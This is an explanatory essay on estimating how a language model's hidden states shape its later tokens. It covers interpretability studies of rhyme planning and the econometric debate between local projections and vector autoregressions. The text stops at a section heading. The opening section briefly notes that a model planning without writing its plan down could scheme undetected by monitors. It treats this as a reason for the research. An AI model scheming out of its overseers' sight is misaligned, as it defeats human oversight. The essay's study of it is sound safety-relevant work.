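# Measuring how far ahead a language model's internal states shape its later outputs

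## Hidden states, later outputs and the response curve

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by computing a probability for every possible next piece, drawing one, adding it to the end and repeating the process. This procedure doesn't require the model to consider anything beyond the next piece, yet models end lines on rhymes and keep long arguments in order, and what a model computes at one point in a text can alter what it writes many positions later. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the internal workings of models, investigate how strong this influence is at each distance and when it amounts to planning. The answers also matter for oversight, because a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting outside monitors, as Hanna and Ameisen warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

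Economists typically describe influence over time with a curve called an impulse response. For example, when a central bank raises its interest rate without warning, output falls over the following quarters, and the impulse response shows the average effect in each quarter. Researchers can plot the same kind of curve for a language model, using positions in the text instead of quarters.

### Inside a transformer

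The pieces of text are called tokens. According to *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026), a typical vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, which are generally larger than a character and smaller than a word. A line break can also be a token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically a list of 1,000 to 10,000 numbers, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. A 500-token text in a 40-layer model produces 20,000 hidden states, and an experimenter with access to the model can record or overwrite any of them.

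Each layer has two parts: a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. It compares the query at position t with the keys at t and all earlier positions, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the values, multiplied by these weights, to the state at t. Every layer runs many of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. Causal masking prevents each position from using information from later ones, so the states of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows. A model generating text therefore stores their keys and values and reuses them for each new token.

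The model uses the last layer's hidden state at position t to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the token at t+1. Sampling means drawing a token according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely token.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe the arrangement as a nonlinear autoregression of very high order. An autoregression predicts the next value of a series from its past values, and here the past can run to about a million tokens. This description explains why tools from econometrics can be applied to language models, though they may fail because the autoregression is nonlinear.

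### Two routes from one position to another

Altering a hidden state at position t changes nothing before t, but it can affect what comes after in two ways. In state-carried influence, attention at later positions reads keys and values computed from the altered state, either directly or through intermediate positions that have already read it. The alteration also passes up through the remaining layers at position t and shifts the probabilities for the next token. If this changes which token the model samples, everything after it builds on a different text, which is text-carried influence.

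The route by which a state can affect later text depends on its location. A state in the last layer has no attention layer above it, so it can affect later text only through the next token. Only attention can pass on a change to a state in the middle of the prompt, because the next token is already there. Once the model begins to write, the two routes combine, since a stored state changes a word and that word changes the next one.

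Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, calls the written text the "exterior", a record anyone can read, and the hidden state the "interior", the only memory that belongs to the network. When a model freely continues two different prompts, its hidden states may differ because they retain information about the prompts or because the continuations themselves differ. Xiang therefore attached the same human-written passage to both prompts and compared the hidden states along it, so any remaining difference must come from the prompts.

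Running a model over a fixed text in this way is called teacher forcing, and letting it continue from its own sampled tokens is called free generation. Teacher forcing takes little compute because a transformer can process all positions of a known text in parallel. It also blocks the text route. Free generation leaves both routes open and so measures the total effect, but it takes many runs to average out the randomness of sampling.

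Neither measurement is the "true" one. If an edit would have made the model write a different sentence, forcing the old sentence on it removes most of the edit's effect. The forced text may also be text that the model would hardly ever produce. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026) took a middle course by using text that the model had written itself, but under only one of the prompts. Llama-3.1-8B wrote poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and was then fed the same tokens under other prompts, some of which asked it to rate the poem instead of writing one.

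### The response curve

Write Y(t+k) for some number measured at position t+k. The response curve is

R(k) = E[ Y(t+k) with the shock at t ] − E[ Y(t+k) without it ],

where E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. The distance k is the horizon, and k = 1 is the next token. A shock is a change that nothing else in the system predicts. A deliberate edit to a hidden state qualifies, so long as the experimenter does not pick the moment for it by looking at where the text was heading anyway.

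Inoue, Jordà and Kuersteiner (2023) give the general form of this definition in *Inference for Local Projections* and note that under random assignment the estimate is the difference between two averages. For a language model, that means continuing the same prompt many times with the edit and many times without it, then subtracting one average from the other at each k. When economists can't randomise, they use regressions. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025) review the two competing kinds, local projections and vector autoregressions (VARs), in *Local Projections or VARs?*.

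In a linear system one curve tells the whole story: twice the shock gives twice the response, whatever the starting point. A nonlinear system is less obliging. Inoue and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that depends on a shock variable s through the terms βs + φs²x, where x describes the current circumstances. Moving s from s₀ to s₀ + δ then changes the outcome by

βδ + φ(δ² + 2δs₀)x,

which varies with the size of the shock, with the starting value and with x. In a language model the starting value is the hidden state before the edit, and x is the entire preceding text. R(k) is therefore always an average over some set of texts, positions and edits, and a curve measured on couplets need not hold for prose. The average can even be zero while individual effects are large and of opposite sign.

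The measurement also depends on the choice of Y. The change in a particular token's log-probability has a sign, so it shows whether the edit made that token more or less likely. This measure suits teacher forcing best, where position t+k holds the same token in both runs. A distance between next-token distributions captures every change, including those that are not of interest. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens w of p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)], where p and q are the two distributions. It is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of a change. In free generation it also needs a baseline, because the distributions of two unedited runs differ too once the runs sample different tokens.

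The rate of a target word is the share of sampled continuations that contain the word, or any word of a target kind. This measure comes closest to what a reader would notice, but the word seldom appears at a fixed horizon. In the couplets studied in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), the rhyme came an average of 8 tokens after the line break.

These measures can give very different results for the same edit. In one of the small open models tested in *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), an edit raised the probability of the target word 157-fold, to 4.5 in a million. That is a large response on a logarithmic scale, but the word would still almost never appear in sampled text.

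### Prediction, influence and planning

Discussions of what models "know" about text they have yet to write tend to conflate three claims about a hidden state: that it predicts later text, that it affects later text, and that the model plans. A couplet can illustrate the differences. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for a rhyme to the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The relevant states are those at the line break, before the model has begun writing its line.

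The state at the line break predicts "rabbit" if an observer could tell from it that "rabbit" was likely to come. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small predictor trained to read such a property from a hidden state. Lindsey and colleagues instead used a tool that splits a model's activity into "features" that each respond to one recognisable thing, and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break.

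A state influences the ending if changing the state changes the ending. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" in their place, the probabilities for the last word changed. The same edit at other positions had no effect.

If the model plans a line, its representation of the last word should also help determine the words before it. The "rabbit" features had this effect. They promoted features for comparisons, which are active before "like a", and when "rabbit" was suppressed, the model wrote a different transition that led up to "habit". However, planned-word features were found in only about half of the poems examined, either because the tool missed them or because the model does not always plan.

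The example suggests a working definition in which a model plans when it represents a later output in advance and that representation makes fitting words more probable in the intervening text. This doesn't imply deliberation. Hanna and Ameisen likewise require a representation that causes the later word and shapes the context before it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call these two parts forward and backward planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also includes the expectation that intermediate tokens change.

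Predicting a later token from a hidden state does not show that the state influences that token. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far ahead, even though the task needs no planning. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gives a more general reason for caution. A hidden state is computed from the prompt, so a capable decoder may be able to reconstruct from it whatever the prompt implies, whether or not the model uses that information. If the prompt contains the words "grab it", for example, a probe trained on enough couplets may learn to find a rhyme itself. In practice, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme from the state at the line break in several large models, but replacing that state redirected the rhyme in only one. Sion adds that, conversely, a failed decoding shows only that the decoder used found nothing in the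 sample tested.

Inferring planning from influence is a subtler mistake. A model continues the prompt "The capital of Texas" with "is" and then "Austin". Hanna and Ameisen suppose that the state at "Texas" already represents Austin and that deleting this representation would prevent the answer. The state would then influence an output beyond the next word, but this would not be planning. The model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so nothing in the intervening text was chosen to suit Austin.

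A hidden state can also affect later outputs as a by-product of predicting the present token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two mechanisms that leave lasting effects. In "pre-caching", a model computes something now only because it will help with later tokens. In "breadcrumbs", the features that best serve the present token happen to help with later tokens too.

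A long-lasting effect also doesn't establish that a model represented later sentences in advance. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) describes an experiment that swaps the first token of a model's written reasoning (for instance, "Okay" for "To"), holds the next 50 to 200 tokens fixed, and measures how much longer the reasoning runs. An effect there would span hundreds of positions, but it could occur simply because the opening makes the model wordier throughout.

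Planning still requires a lasting effect. If a state holds the plan for a word at distance k, changing the plan must change the output at k. The required effect is the total effect in free generation, which includes any effect through the intermediate words. A plan may act only by selecting those words, which then make the ending likely on their own. Under teacher forcing, which fixes the intermediate words, the effect at k could then vanish. Editing one copy of a plan may also have no effect at k if another copy remains intact. Maar and colleagues suspect that in some models, information about the rhyme bypasses the line break and comes directly from the last word of the first line. A flat curve for one state therefore does not rule out a plan held elsewhere.

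### Three shapes

A response curve may decay steadily. Xiang compared the hidden states from two different prompts followed by the same text. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference between them falls roughly as t^(−α), where t is the distance and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. Each doubling of the distance therefore leaves about 62 to 68 per cent of the difference. Marklová and colleagues measured changes in token probability and fitted an exponential instead, in which the decaying part of the effect halves about every 84 tokens.

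Both curves show the effect of changing the prompt, which is a much broader intervention than editing one state. The decay is probably due to dilution, since a fixed stretch of text receives a smaller share of attention as the text grows. Networks with random weights also show the decay, but it is slower, with α between 0.2 and 0.5. The architecture therefore produces a long tail even before the model has learned anything it could use to plan.

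The curve may also fall for a while and then level off. This plateau suggests a lasting condition that keeps affecting the model or that the text keeps renewing, such as its language or tone. In two of the five models that Marklová and colleagues compared, Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect of asking for a rating did not fall to the level of a mere rewording within 100 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decaying part of the curve started at 0.043 and the estimated plateau was 0.0016, with an interval from zero to 0.0165, so 100 tokens were too few to tell a low plateau from none.

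The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the statistical dependence between a model's states before it writes and its states while writing fades quickly in one task but holds steady or even rises in another. However, the paper measures dependence, not the effect of a shock. In free generation, a plateau can also occur simply because one changed word early on is enough to make two texts differ from then on.

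The response curve most relevant to planning stays near zero and then peaks late. Editing a stored rhyme should have little effect on most of the next line and a large effect on its last word. Maar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma2 9B that would produce this curve. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they contribute much to the prediction only at a few positions, usually near the end. The peak was missing in Jacopin's smaller models, where edits at the line break changed the next word but not the rhyme.

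A late peak shows that the model stored something specific and used it later, which dilution cannot explain. The Austin example would also produce a late peak, although it involves retrieval without planning. If the model were writing towards "rabbit", it should also show a smaller response a few words earlier, at "like", so a late peak with nothing before it suggests retrieval alone. These early responses are easy to miss, because lines differ in length and averaging at fixed token counts blurs them along with the peak. To detect them, it is better to count positions backwards from the rhyme.

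## Two ways to estimate a response curve: local projections and vector autoregressions

Economists usually have to estimate a response curve from a single history, often about 200 quarters long. The older of their two methods, the structural vector autoregression (VAR), dates back to Christopher Sims's work in 1980. Òscar Jordà introduced local projections in 2005 and claimed that they are less sensitive to errors in the model because they use a separate regression for each horizon. This led to the conventional wisdom that VARs are more precise and local projections are safer, though for many years little formal analysis supported it.

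### A separate regression for each horizon

Suppose that y is the outcome, x is the variable whose effect the researcher wants to know, and w is the list of all observed series, including x and y. A local projection at horizon k is the regression

y(t+k) = μₖ + βₖx(t) + γₖ′r(t) + δₖ,₁′w(t−1) + … + δₖ,ₚ′w(t−p) + error.

Here r(t) contains any other variables from the same period that the researcher needs to hold constant, and p is the number of earlier periods (lags) the regression controls for. The researcher fits the equation by least squares separately at each horizon k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Plotting the coefficients β₀, β₁, β₂, … against k gives the estimated response curve. The method doesn't constrain neighbouring coefficients to be similar, so curves from short samples tend to look jagged. Longer horizons also leave less data, because with T periods the regression at horizon k can use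 only T − p − k of them.

A standard result about least squares makes clear what βₖ measures. Regress x(t) on all the controls and keep the residual, x̃(t), which is the part of x(t) that the controls do not predict. Then

βₖ = Cov(y(t+k), x̃(t)) / Var(x̃(t)).

The residual x̃ is treated as the shock. The research design, not the estimator, determines whether it can be interpreted causally. If x is already unpredictable, as a random edit is, then x̃ is just x.

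### One model, iterated forward

A VAR describes how all the series move from one period to the next:

w(t) = c + A₁w(t−1) + … + Aₚw(t−p) + u(t).

Each A is a matrix of coefficients, and u(t) is the vector of one-step forecast errors. The researcher fits this model once and uses it to calculate the response at every horizon.

The forecast errors of different series usually move together, so the researcher must first decide what counts as a shock to x. In the simplest scheme, the researcher orders the series and assumes that a shock to one series can affect only that series and later ones within the same period. If inflation comes before the interest rate, for example, a surprise change in the interest rate cannot move inflation until the next quarter. The researcher writes the covariance matrix of u as BB′, where B has only zeros above its diagonal. The column of B for x gives the immediate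 effect of a one-standard-deviation shock. A shock that the researcher observes directly comes first in the order.

The model then carries the shock forward. Start with C₀, the identity matrix, and compute

Cₖ = A₁Cₖ₋₁ + A₂Cₖ₋₂ + … + AₘCₖ₋ₘ,

where m is the smaller of k and p. The response of y at horizon k is the row of Cₖ for y multiplied by the column of B for x.

With one series and one lag, the model is y(t) = ρy(t−1) + u(t), and the recursion gives a response of ρᵏ after k periods. If ρ is 0.9, the curve runs 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. The researcher estimates ρ only from the relationship between neighbouring periods, then calculates the response at longer horizons from the formula. Similarly, the researcher estimates the coefficients of a VAR with p lags from data up to p periods apart and extrapolates the responses beyond p.

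### The same target

The two procedures look like rivals, yet Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2021), in *Local Projections and VARs Estimate the Same Impulse Responses*, proved that with unlimited data and unlimited lags they produce the same curve. A VAR with enough lags reproduces every covariance between the series, at every distance in time. Forecasts built up from it step by step then coincide with forecasts from a regression that makes the jump in one go. A response is a difference between two forecasts, one with the shock and one without, so the responses coincide too. The VAR's response to a one-standard-deviation shock works out as

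Cov(y(t+k), x̃(t)) / SD(x̃(t)),

which is βₖ multiplied by the standard deviation of x̃. This factor is the same at every horizon and only changes the units.

The proof assumes that the series are stationary, meaning that their averages and covariances stay the same over time, but it does not assume that the process behind them is linear. In large samples, local projections therefore offer no more protection from nonlinearity than VARs do, contrary to a common belief, because both estimate the same best linear approximation to the true responses. Plagborg-Møller and Wolf add that this approximation may differ greatly from the nonlinear system's actual responses. They also show that any scheme for isolating a shock in a VAR has a counterpart in local projections, so switching estimators does not make a doubtful causal claim more credible.

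When both methods use p lags, their curves agree closely up to horizon p but can differ beyond it. A VAR with p lags, fitted by least squares, matches the covariances between values up to p periods apart, but generally does not match those between values further apart. If x is an unpredictable shock, the agreement up to horizon p is exact. Plagborg-Møller and Wolf took a well-known model of the US economy, assumed unlimited data and computed how output responds to a surprise in government spending. With four lags, the local projection gave the correct response at every horizon, while the VAR was correct for four quarters and then drifted away from the correct response.

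### A response that arrives six steps late

A small example shows how badly a short VAR can fail. Let

y(t) = x(t) + 0.8x(t−6),

where x is white noise, a series whose values are all independent of one another. A shock of 1 to x raises y by 1 at once, does nothing for five periods, raises y by 0.8 in the sixth and then has no further effect.

Suppose we fit a VAR with one lag to x and y. Since x is white noise, it can't be forecast, and the coefficients in its equation are zero. The equation for y uses x(t−1) and y(t−1) as predictors. y(t) consists of x(t) and x(t−6), while y(t−1) consists of x(t−1) and x(t−7). Neither predictor shares a term with y(t), so these coefficients are also zero. With A₁ = 0, the recursion gives Cₖ = 0 for every k above 0, so the estimated response is zero after the first period.

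Adding lags two through five doesn't help, because x(t−6) enters the equation only with the sixth lag. Its coefficient is then 0.8, all the others are zero, and the recursion gives a response of 0.8 at horizon 6. A local projection gives the same number with one lag as a control, or none, because it regresses y(t+6) directly on x(t), and y(t+6) equals x(t+6) + 0.8x(t).

| Horizon | True response | VAR with 1 to 5 lags | VAR with 6 lags | Local projection |
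|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 and beyond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates approach these values as the sample grows, even if independent noise is added to y. In a finite sample, the one-lag VAR's standard error is also misleadingly small. With 240 observations, its coefficients are around 0.1 instead of exactly zero, and the response at horizon 6 depends on products of six such numbers, so the estimate and its standard error are usually smaller than a thousandth. The local projection gives about 0.8, with a standard error of roughly 0.06.

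A researcher who adds lags one at a time and stops when the fit no longer improves would never reach the sixth lag. Comparing all lag lengths up to, say, eight would probably reveal the delayed effect, because it is so large. Omitted dynamics are harder to detect when they are small.

### What the flexibility costs

Despite examples like this one, people use short VARs to reduce noise. An estimator can be wrong on average, which is bias, or its estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, which is variance. Mean squared error, the usual overall measure, is the squared bias plus the variance.

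Montiel Olea and colleagues demonstrate the trade-off with a series that is almost, but not quite, a one-lag autoregression:

y(t) = ρy(t−1) + ε(t) + αε(t−1).

They set ρ to 0.85 and α to 0.1 and simulated samples of 240 observations. From horizon 1 onwards the true response is ρᵏ + αρᵏ⁻¹. A one-lag VAR estimates ρ and raises it to the power k, which leads to a bias of approximately

kρᵏ⁻¹(1−ρ²)α − ρᵏ⁻¹α.

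The subtracted term is the part of the true response that ρᵏ leaves out. The other term is there because the leftover shock αε(t−1) is correlated with y(t−1), which inflates the estimate of ρ. At horizon 2 the true response is 0.81 and the VAR estimates centre on about 0.77; at horizon 10 the true response is 0.22 and the estimates centre on about 0.26. The VAR uses a single number, ρ, for both the first step and the rate of decay, so the estimated curve starts too low and fades too slowly.

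In these simulations, the local projection estimates had little bias but higher variance than the VAR estimates. Giving the VAR four lags removed nearly all its bias out to horizon 4, but raised its variance there to that of the local projection. Adding more lags had the same two effects at longer horizons.

In practice, the trade-off depends on the data. Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2022) investigated it in an unusually large simulation study, *Local Projections vs. VARs*. They started from a model in which six hidden factors drive 207 quarterly series for the US economy. From it they drew 6,000 sets of five series, half for studying monetary policy shocks and half for government spending shocks. Each set is a separate data-generating process with a known true response curve. These curves vary considerably, and the typical one changes direction twice. For each process, they simulated 5,000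 histories of 200 quarters and applied each estimator, normally with four lags.

Up to horizon 4 the ordinary versions of the two methods performed alike. Beyond it, local projections kept their bias near zero but had much higher variance. To compare them, Li and colleagues scored each estimate by

ω × bias² + (1 − ω) × variance,

where ω expresses how much a researcher minds bias. For a local projection to be the better choice, squared bias usually had to count at least four times as much as variance, which means an ω of 0.8 or more. Even then it won only at intermediate horizons.

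Shrinkage did better still for many purposes. A shrinkage estimator pulls the estimates towards a pattern the researcher considers plausible beforehand, accepting some bias in return for less variance. Penalised local projections pull the curve towards a quadratic function of the horizon. Bayesian VARs pull the coefficients towards a simple model, which in this study had no dynamics. Unless the researcher cared overwhelmingly about bias, penalised local projections were best at short horizons, and Bayesian or ordinary VARs were best at longer ones. The ordinary local projection was almost never the best choice. Halving the sample to 100 quarters strengthened the case for shrinkage, because it increased the variances more than the biases.

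These results depend partly on the kind of process simulated. All the true responses eventually die out, and a VAR fitted to stationary data forces its estimates towards zero at long horizons, so its bias and variance are both low there. A researcher who doesn't know how quickly the effect fades, or whether it fades at all, can't count on this advantage. Favouring smooth curves can also be unhelpful. In the six-step example, it would lower the spike at horizon 6 and raise the zeros on either side, but a spike like that may be what a researcher studying a language model is looking for.

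### Intervals that contain the truth

Researchers normally report an interval with each estimate. A 90 per cent confidence interval should contain the true response in 90 per cent of samples, and the share of samples in which it does is called its coverage. Bias matters more for coverage than for mean squared error, because a narrow interval centred in the wrong place will usually miss the true response. If the bias is d standard errors, coverage is the probability that a normal variable with mean d and variance 1 falls between −1.64 and 1.64. This is 90 per cent at d = 0 and about 36 per cent at d = 2.

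A VAR can acquire a bias of this size from a very slight error in its specification. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic*, derived the largest bias possible. Let m be the fraction of the variance of the model's error term that comes from lagged shocks the VAR has failed to capture. Then, in large samples,

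|bias| / SE(VAR) ≤ √(T × m) × √(SE(LP)² / SE(VAR)² − 1),

where SE stands for the standard error of each estimator and LP for local projection. Some pattern of omitted dynamics always reaches this limit. Suppose that m is 1 per cent, the sample has 100 observations and the VAR's standard error is 0.4 times that of the local projection. The bias can then be 2.29 times the VAR's standard error, and a nominal 90 per cent interval may cover the truth less than 30 per cent of the time.

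The bound is zero only if the two standard errors are equal. As Montiel Olea and colleagues point out, this means a VAR is safe from bias only when it has so many lags that it is as imprecise as a local projection. Widening the VAR's interval to allow for the worst bias usually makes it about as wide as the local projection's, or wider.

A short VAR can have a smaller mean squared error than the local projection and still give a bad interval. Its mean squared error is smaller whenever its bias, measured in its own standard errors, is below √(SE(LP)²/SE(VAR)² − 1). When SE(VAR)/SE(LP) is 0.4, this threshold is again 2.29. A VAR with a bias of two standard errors then has the smaller mean squared error, but its 90 per cent interval contains the true value in only slightly more than a third of samples.

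Similar numbers appear in published economics. In *Local Projections or Vector Autoregressions?*, the published version of their 2025 primer, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2026) re-estimated 385 responses from four applications concerning monetary policy, taxes, government purchases and technology. At horizons beyond a year, the VAR's standard error was typically about 0.4 times that of the local projection, and the two estimates often differed by more than two VAR standard errors. Part of that gap is noise in the local projections, so it overstates the VAR's bias, but it is still large enough to make the VAR intervals hard to trust.

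Simulations support the same conclusion. The primer used 400 processes based on US data, half stationary and half not, with 1,000 simulated samples of 240 quarters each. Choosing the number of lags by the Akaike information criterion, a standard rule that rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients, gave fewer than two on average. With lags chosen this way, the VAR's nominal 90 per cent intervals covered the true response less than 80 per cent of the time for a clear majority of processes at every horizon beyond 2. VARs with more lags did somewhat better. Local projections had coverage close to 90 per cent for most processes, while Bayesian VARs and penalised local projections, which do well on mean squared error, had coverage far below that.

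The theoretical bound describes the worst case, and real data may be less harmful to the VAR. The simulations partly support this. With four lags, the average value of √(T × m) across the stationary processes was 2.64, and in the worst case any value above 1 gives the VAR a higher mean squared error than local projections. The VAR usually had the lower error anyway, so the omitted dynamics were mostly not of the most harmful kind. But they still badly reduced the coverage of the VAR's confidence intervals, and a researcher with a single dataset can't tell which kind of omitted dynamics it has.

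The natural test, which rejects the VAR if its estimate differs too much from the local projection's, offers little protection against misspecification. Montiel Olea and colleagues calculate that when m is 1/T, or about 0.4 per cent with 240 observations, a test at the 10 per cent level detects the most harmful misspecification only 26 per cent of the time. The same misspecification reduces the coverage of the VAR's 90 per cent interval to below 48 per cent if the VAR's standard error is less than half that of the local projection.

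### Why local projections tolerate omitted lags

A local projection with a few lags also leaves out relevant information, but the 2024 paper attributes its better performance to a property called double robustness. The regression uses past data both to predict the outcome y(t+k) and to predict x(t), so that only the unpredictable part of x remains. An omitted lag biases the estimate only if it matters for both predictions, because the bias is proportional to the product of the two prediction errors. In the six-step example, omitting lags caused no bias because x was white noise, which past data cannot predict.

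When both errors are small, their product is much smaller. If each is 0.1 in a sample of 10,000, the local projection's bias is on the order of 0.01, about the size of a typical standard error in such a sample, and it soon becomes negligible as the errors shrink. A VAR's bias is on the order of the error itself, or 0.1, which is ten standard errors. In large samples, local projection intervals therefore keep their coverage even when the misspecification is so large that a test would almost certainly detect it.

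This protection requires the regression to include the lags that strongly predict the outcome or x. In the almost-autoregressive series above, a local projection with no lagged controls can have a bias as large as its standard deviation. The proof also covers only omitted dynamics in a system close to a linear VAR, and Montiel Olea and colleagues only conjecture that the protection extends to small nonlinearities.

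To test the theory, they simulated 5,000 samples of 240 quarters from the Smets–Wouters model, a standard model of the US economy, and estimated how inflation responds to a shock to wage costs. With the lag length chosen by the Akaike criterion, typically two, the VAR intervals had too little coverage at all but the shortest horizons, while the local projection intervals stayed close to the intended level. With four or eight lags, the VAR intervals had nearly the right coverage up to horizon 4 or 8, but over those horizons they were about as wide as the local projection intervals. Their coverage was wrong again at longer horizons. Increasing the sample to 2,000 quarters did not fix this, because a larger sample reduces noise but not the error from omitted dynamics.

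### Persistent series and short samples

Local projections are biased when the sample is short and the series is persistent, meaning that it returns to normal slowly after a disturbance. Edward Herbst and Benjamin Johannsen found in 2024 that this bias makes effects look shorter-lived than they are. VARs have a similar bias.

The cause is easiest to see in a regression of y(t+k) on an observed white-noise shock and an intercept, with no other controls. The intercept makes the regression measure everything relative to the sample average. A shock with a lasting effect also raises that average, so part of its effect is subtracted out. At each horizon, the estimate is too low by roughly the sum of the whole response curve divided by the number of observations. If a response starts at 1 and shrinks by 5 per cent each period, it sums to 20, so with 200 observations the estimates are too low by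 nearly 0.1. That error is small relative to the true response of 0.95 at horizon 1, but it removes most of the true response of 0.13 at horizon 40.

Herbst and Johannsen proposed a bias correction that adjusts the estimate at each horizon using the corrected estimates at earlier horizons. Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf later found in simulations that it removes only part of the bias and adds some variance. Montiel Olea and colleagues still recommend it, and reasonably argue that anyone who has chosen local projections has already decided to put reducing bias first. In their simulations, the correction made almost no difference for stationary series but a substantial difference for non-stationary series at medium and long horizons.

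Persistence also complicates the intervals. The regression may relate one slowly drifting series to another, and the usual normal approximation can then fail. Including lagged controls even when x is an observed shock, known as lag augmentation, helps because the estimate then depends on the residual x̃, which does not drift, and so stays approximately normal. VAR intervals have another problem at long horizons, where the response is a high power of the estimated coefficients and the standard error formulas rely on a straight-line approximation to that power. Local projection intervals can therefore be more accurate even when the VAR has exactly the right lags.

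Lag augmentation also simplifies the standard errors. The errors of a local projection are correlated across neighbouring periods because they contain many of the same later shocks, and textbooks usually prescribe a correction for this. But the precision of the estimate depends on the product of the error and x̃. If the shocks are unpredictable from both their past and their future values, these products are uncorrelated over time, and ordinary standard errors that allow for changing variance are enough. For non-stationary series at long horizons, only bootstrap intervals performed well in the primer's simulations. This bootstrap fits a VAR to the data, generates many artificial histories from it by reshuffling blocks of its residuals, and applies the local projection to each one to measure how much the estimates vary.

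### Choosing lags and reporting the result

A VAR can also help choose the controls for a local projection. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest fitting one to the outcome, x and other likely predictors, selecting the number of lags with the Akaike criterion, and then using that many lags of these variables as controls in the local projections. This method tends to give too few lags for a VAR's own response curve, but double robustness makes the same error mostly harmless in a local projection. Anyone who prefers to report VAR intervals should keep adding lags until the intervals are about as wide as those from local projections.

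The published version of the primer is less critical of short VARs than the March 2025 version. The earlier version discouraged their use, although it accepted reporting their point estimates alongside a local projection or a much longer VAR. The published version calls VARs with a moderate number of lags attractive for forecasting, or when a policy analysis needs a single best number, but maintains that their intervals cannot be trusted. As a compromise, it suggests reporting the point estimate from a VAR of moderate length with the interval from a local projection. This gives the reader a good estimate and a fair idea of how far off it may be, though the estimate may not be in the middle of the interval, or even inside it.

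## What makes an estimated influence causal

Whether an estimated response is causal depends on the source of the variation in x̃(t), the part of x(t) left over after the controls. Choosing between local projections and VARs does not settle this, as Montiel Olea and colleagues emphasise. The curve shows the effect of x if the variation comes from a coin toss, but it mixes two effects if the variation comes from something that also moves the outcome. Identification means finding a design, or defending an assumption, that rules out the second case.

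### How economists isolate a shock

Sometimes a researcher can observe the shock directly. If an asset price jumps within minutes of a central bank's announcement, little else can explain the jump, so the size of the jump measures the surprise. For a language model, the corresponding shock is a random number that the experimenter draws to decide whether, or how strongly, to edit a hidden state. The experimenter knows the number exactly and knows that nothing in the text influenced it.

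Without such a measurement, researchers often rely on a recursive ordering, such as the assumption that the interest rate cannot move inflation within the quarter. Economists dispute such timing assumptions, but the order of computation in a transformer is known. A hidden state cannot affect earlier positions, or lower layers at its own position. Researchers can use this order to decide which variables to hold constant, but doing so may leave no variation in the state.

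An instrument is a variable that shifts x and affects the outcome only through x. Dividing the outcome's response to the instrument by x's response to it gives the effect of x. A random edit to a low layer could serve as an instrument for a feature in a higher one. Suppose the edit raises a "rabbit" feature by 2 units and the log-probability of ending the line on "rabbit" by 0.6. The feature's effect would be 0.3 per unit, provided the edit affects the rhyme only through this feature. This assumption is hard to defend in a transformer, because later positions can read the edited layer directly. Rewording the prompt is a worse instrument, since it changes the states at every position that follows.

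Many VAR studies also assume invertibility, which means that current and past values of the observed series are enough to recover the shocks. The assumption fails if, for instance, firms hear of a tax rise before it shows up in any series in the dataset. It also fails when a VAR is fitted to a few hundred features from a single layer of a language model, because the forecast errors then contain information that reaches those features from tokens and states outside the dataset. Recording every token, probability and edit avoids this problem.

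### Nothing left to regress on

Suppose a researcher has a large collection of couplets, with the model's hidden states, and wants to know whether the state at the line break affects the rhyme. The words of the first line influence both, so the researcher has to hold them constant. But once training has fixed the model's weights, the state is a function of the tokens so far:

h(t) = f(w(1), w(2), …, w(t)).

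Two runs with the same prefix have the same state, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the controls capture the whole prefix, they predict h(t) perfectly and x̃ is zero everywhere. The local projection coefficient is then zero divided by zero. Collecting more couplets doesn't help, because each new prefix also has only one state.

In practice, a regression would still return an estimate, because nobody controls for an entire prefix. A few earlier tokens or states used as controls leave some of h(t) unexplained. This residual contains information about the omitted tokens, along with nonlinear combinations of tokens that a linear regression cannot reproduce. Either may be related to the rhyme through a path that bypasses h(t), so the residual is not a shock.

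In two imaginary models, a feature at the line break equals 1 if the first line ends in "grab it" and 0 otherwise, and the second line ends in "rabbit" only in the former case. Model A chooses its rhyme by reading this feature, while model B ignores it and looks back at the words "grab it". The recorded feature and text are identical in the two models, so no analysis of them can tell the models apart. Regressing the rhyme on the feature gives a coefficient of 1 for both, and controlling for the end of the first line leaves no variation in the feature or the rhyme. Setting the feature to zero, however, removes the rhyme in model A and has no effect in model B. Attention patterns would offer a clue, but a head can attend to a position without using the information there. Ma and Rui may have met both kinds of model, since they could decode the coming rhyme in several but redirect it in only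 one.

### Randomness in the tokens

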